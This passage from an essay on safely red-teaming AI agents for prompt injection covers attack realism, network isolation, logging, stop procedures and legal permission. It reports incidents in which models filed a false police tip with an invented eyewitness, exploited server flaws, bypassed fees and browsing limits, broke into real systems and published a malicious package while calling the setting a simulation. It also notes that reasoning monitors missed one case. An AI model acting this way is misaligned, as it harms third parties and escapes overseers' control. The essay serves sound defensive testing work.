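People who favor imitating a capable attacker in tests argue that present attacks are a poor guide to later ones, because attackers can change a payload in minutes, while a company may keep an agent for years. For example, a company that had tested GPT-5 Mini only with AgentDojo's stock attack would not have learned how well the automated search by Nasr and colleagues would work. Willison argues that a filter that stops 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because attackers will look for the remaining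 1%. That is true when an attacker can keep trying and has something valuable to gain, but a 99% filter works very well against pranks that nobody revises.

Finding the remaining 1% is also getting easier. Researchers have published attack tools such as RL-Hammer and PISmith, and the security company Flashpoint found that criminals now routinely use AI in their work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026). Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* reports that, in ordinary software, the time attackers need to exploit a flaw is shrinking faster than the time companies need to fix it. Google expects prompt injections on the web to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and the cost of attacking them is falling.

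Google's own scan is some evidence against a rapid change, since the theft methods published in 2025 had not spread widely by February 2026. Perhaps criminals still earn more by deceiving people than by attacking agents. That could change quickly once agents routinely handle money, and a company that waits for payloads to appear in a public archive will learn of it late.

Tests with current attacks are best for decisions that a company can easily reverse, such as which filter to switch on, which alarms to set and whether an update has made its agent worse. These tests also take little work, because Khodayari and colleagues have published their payloads, without the site addresses. Testers can run the payloads through their own agent and repeat the tests when newer collections appear. Tests with a capable attacker are better for decisions that are hard to undo or that expose the company to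 a large loss, such as whether to give the agent a payment card, release a new model or rely on a defense for several years.

Testers can also combine real attacks with adaptive ones, because field studies show more about attackers' goals and routes than about the most effective wording. They could copy Zscaler's fake documentation page, including its $3 license and its place in the search results, and then let an adaptive attacker rewrite the text. If the agent ignores the original but pays after the twentieth revision, testers know that it resisted the scam already in circulation and roughly how much work a more determined scammer would need to do.

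## When tests reach real systems

If testers put a copy of Zscaler's fake documentation page high in real search results, strangers' coding agents would find it too, and some might pay. An agent with a live connection can also do damage on sites unrelated to the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases of such damage, none of which involved an attacker.

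### A false tip about a murder

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had the job of inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips on open homicides. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled in the tip form as if it might have information about a real case. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) adds that Claude made up an eyewitness account.

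Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police hadn't noticed the tip because it had gone to spam, and it never reached an investigator. They called the delay of more than two months unacceptable, and Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports their complaint that Anthropic didn't inform them for months. Anthropic didn't know about the tip itself until the last nine days of that period, so the main failure was that nobody had checked the logs.

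Anthropic says that this and the other cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. The police pointed out that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators". Anthropic is probably right about the impact, but it was small partly because the tip happened to land in spam. If it had got through, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

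### Ordinary tasks on the live web

Anthropic's report covers four kinds of behavior. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed a token or fee requirement to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. Park's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, lists the evaluations where these behaviors occurred, including BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online), OSWorld (computer use), and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). Some cases came from Anthropic's internal use of Claude.

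None of the cases Anthropic describes in detail arose from an attack task. In one, Claude Mythos Preview had to run a scientific analysis with a public tool on a university's server. When the tool returned an error, Claude exploited a flaw in the server's software to run the calculation there anyway. Anthropic calls most of these behaviors "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. A hijacked agent may be just as persistent in pursuing the attacker's goal, so a team that plants payloads needs stronger containment than one that only gives the agent hard questions.

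Anthropic ran these evaluations on the live web because a search for obscure facts is hard to simulate. Other developers also run the public benchmarks live, so results from a sealed version couldn't be compared with theirs. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has now cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Park explains that the suspension will last until Anthropic has checked its security and monitoring.

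Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier incidents, in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Claude played the attacker in those exercises, and its targets were supposed to be fictional. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In a separate incident that July, an OpenAI agent under evaluation reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

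### Sealing the network

A closed network is the strongest safeguard. In its September assessment of the four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic concluded that they would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But a closed network also reduces realism more than any other safeguard. The agent can't use a real search engine, the sites never change, and the agent may infer from unresponsive services that it is in a test.

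As a compromise, testers can let the agent read live pages but block what it tries to submit. A proxy like the one Chen and colleagues built could answer form submissions itself instead of forwarding them, which would have stopped the false murder tip. But a page request can still carry stolen data in its URL, as EchoLeak's image request could, or trigger an action on a badly built site.

Before each run, testers should also check from inside the test environment that it can't reach the internet. All four cybersecurity prompts falsely stated that Claude had no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 then uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with increasingly clear evidence,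 the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic also recreated the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. Telling an agent that it is in a simulation is therefore risky, because it may make the agent more dangerous if the environment's isolation from real systems fails.

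Testers can instead state in the task which systems the agent may touch and what it may do there. None of the four prompts did this. Anthropic thinks clearer limits might also have prevented some of the failures in its October report. In one of the cybersecurity runs, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized it. But real users seldom spell out such limits, and a rule against sending data anywhere also warns the agent about the attack being tested. Written limits aren't reliable either. According to Novaknown, Haiku had been instructed not to submit anything destructive.

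### Fake secrets and harmless endings

Stand-in data limits the loss if every other safeguard fails, but invented records are usually less detailed and tidier than real ones. An agent may detect the difference, or find the payload more easily than it would in a mailbox with ten years of clutter.

The names in the data need as much care as the secrets. In one of Anthropic's exercises, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Testers can avoid such accidents by using web addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which are reserved by the internet's standards body and never lead to a real site. But those endings also show the agent that it is in a test. A team that wants a believable address can register one itself. An agent that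 escapes the closed network will then still reach the team's own server.

Many red teams also make the attack's last step harmless. Guardio's fake CAPTCHA delivered a harmless file, and Block's red team first made goose open a music video. This is safe, but an agent that would refuse to delete a database may still play a song, so the measured success rate can be too high. A harmless last step also leaves the company's alarms untested.

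It is better to leave the harmful request unchanged and intercept the resulting action. For example, when the agent presses "pay", the test software records the order and returns an ordinary confirmation without moving any money. The agent faces the same decision as it would in real use. The test omits only what would have happened next, such as a bank's fraud check or a warning email to the customer.

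### Keeping other people's agents out

The 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package belonged to people outside the exercise. A red team can cause the same kind of accident by putting a hostile package, page or MCP server on the public internet, even if it built the infrastructure for the test. The server should accept connections only from the test's own machines, because some crawlers ignore a line asking search engines to stay away. Test packages should be kept in a private registry.

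Because of these limits, testers can't measure whether an agent would have found the trap by itself. The scammer in Zscaler's report depended on search results, where a page behind an access list doesn't appear. Testers can insert the page into a copied set of results, but then they have to guess how high a real scammer's page would have ranked.

If the test attack has to be public, its payload can ask for something that exists only in the test, such as the invented booking code. A stranger's agent that obeyed the payload would find nothing to send. Because the attack is written for one mailbox, it is less general than a criminal's would be.

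### Logs, a way to stop and a clean-up

Logging barely reduces realism if it happens outside the agent, for example on the server that receives the stolen data. Reading the logs in time is harder. Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving six harmful runs in total, or about one harmful run per 23,500 transcripts. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing a harmful run.

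Automated review can also miss incidents. The first search missed a fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that Anthropic didn't realize had internet access. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but these missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A log of every outside address that a test machine contacts would help with both problems because it doesn't depend on what the agent believes.

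A stop procedure should name a person who can end the test at any hour and say how the defenders can reach that person, as Block's defenders needed to. Software can act faster than a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a human.

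Automatic stops distort the results if testers count a stopped run as a failed attack, because the agent might have gone on to complete it. Stopped runs need their own category. The agent also needs a way to abort its task. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Adding an exit makes the test slightly easier for the agent if the real product has none, but this drawback is small.

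After the test, the team has to take down the pages and packages, close the accounts and cancel any credentials it issued. Removal can prevent others from repeating the test, so the team should keep a sealed copy. It should also check for copies it can't delete, since public archives may have saved the page and anyone who installed a package still has it. Leftover payloads also confuse researchers who scan the web for real attacks. One example of data theft that Google found turned out to be an experiment.

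### Whose permission

A company can authorize attacks on its own computers, accounts and agents. If the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the company also needs the vendor's permission, which may be in the vendor's terms or its rules for reporting security flaws. A customer who pays for an office assistant can usually fill a test mailbox with hostile emails, but that doesn't entitle them to probe the vendor's link filter or try to reach another customer's files.

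Getting consent from users is harder, because a test they know about no longer measures how they behave. When a company tests its own staff, management normally gives permission on their behalf, and a few people outside the red team should know the plan. The company also has to decide beforehand what the red team may do with private messages or passwords it finds on an employee's laptop. Management can't consent for customers, job applicants or guests who are in the same chat.

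Third parties are the easiest to forget. The Philadelphia police had not agreed to take part, and the organizations whose agents ran Tenet Security's code may not have either. Tenet could have shown that the attack worked on real developers' machines by recruiting volunteers, though the smaller sample would have been weaker evidence that the problem was widespread.

### Legal protection for good-faith research

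The US law that matters most to testers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. In May 2022, the Department of Justice adopted a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under this law. To qualify, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the findings mainly to make that kind of system safer. A closed network, stand-in data and a written stop procedure are therefore useful evidence of good faith as well as good practice.

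The policy gives limited protection. It guides prosecutors but isn't a defense in court, and the department can change it. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, foreign governments or a company that wants to sue. It covers only security flaws, which probably includes a hijack that leaks a password but may not include an agent that gives biased hotel recommendations.

HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting security flaws, published a safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. Organizations that adopt it promise to treat good-faith research on their AI systems as authorized and not to take legal action over it. This helps where older rules for security research leave it unclear whether they cover tricking a model. But an organization can make this promise only for systems it controls. In the hotel test, the agent's developer could agree not to sue a researcher who hijacked the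 agent, but it couldn't give permission to post a hostile review on a real hotel's page. The researcher would have to get permission from the site's owner or build a mock hotel page.
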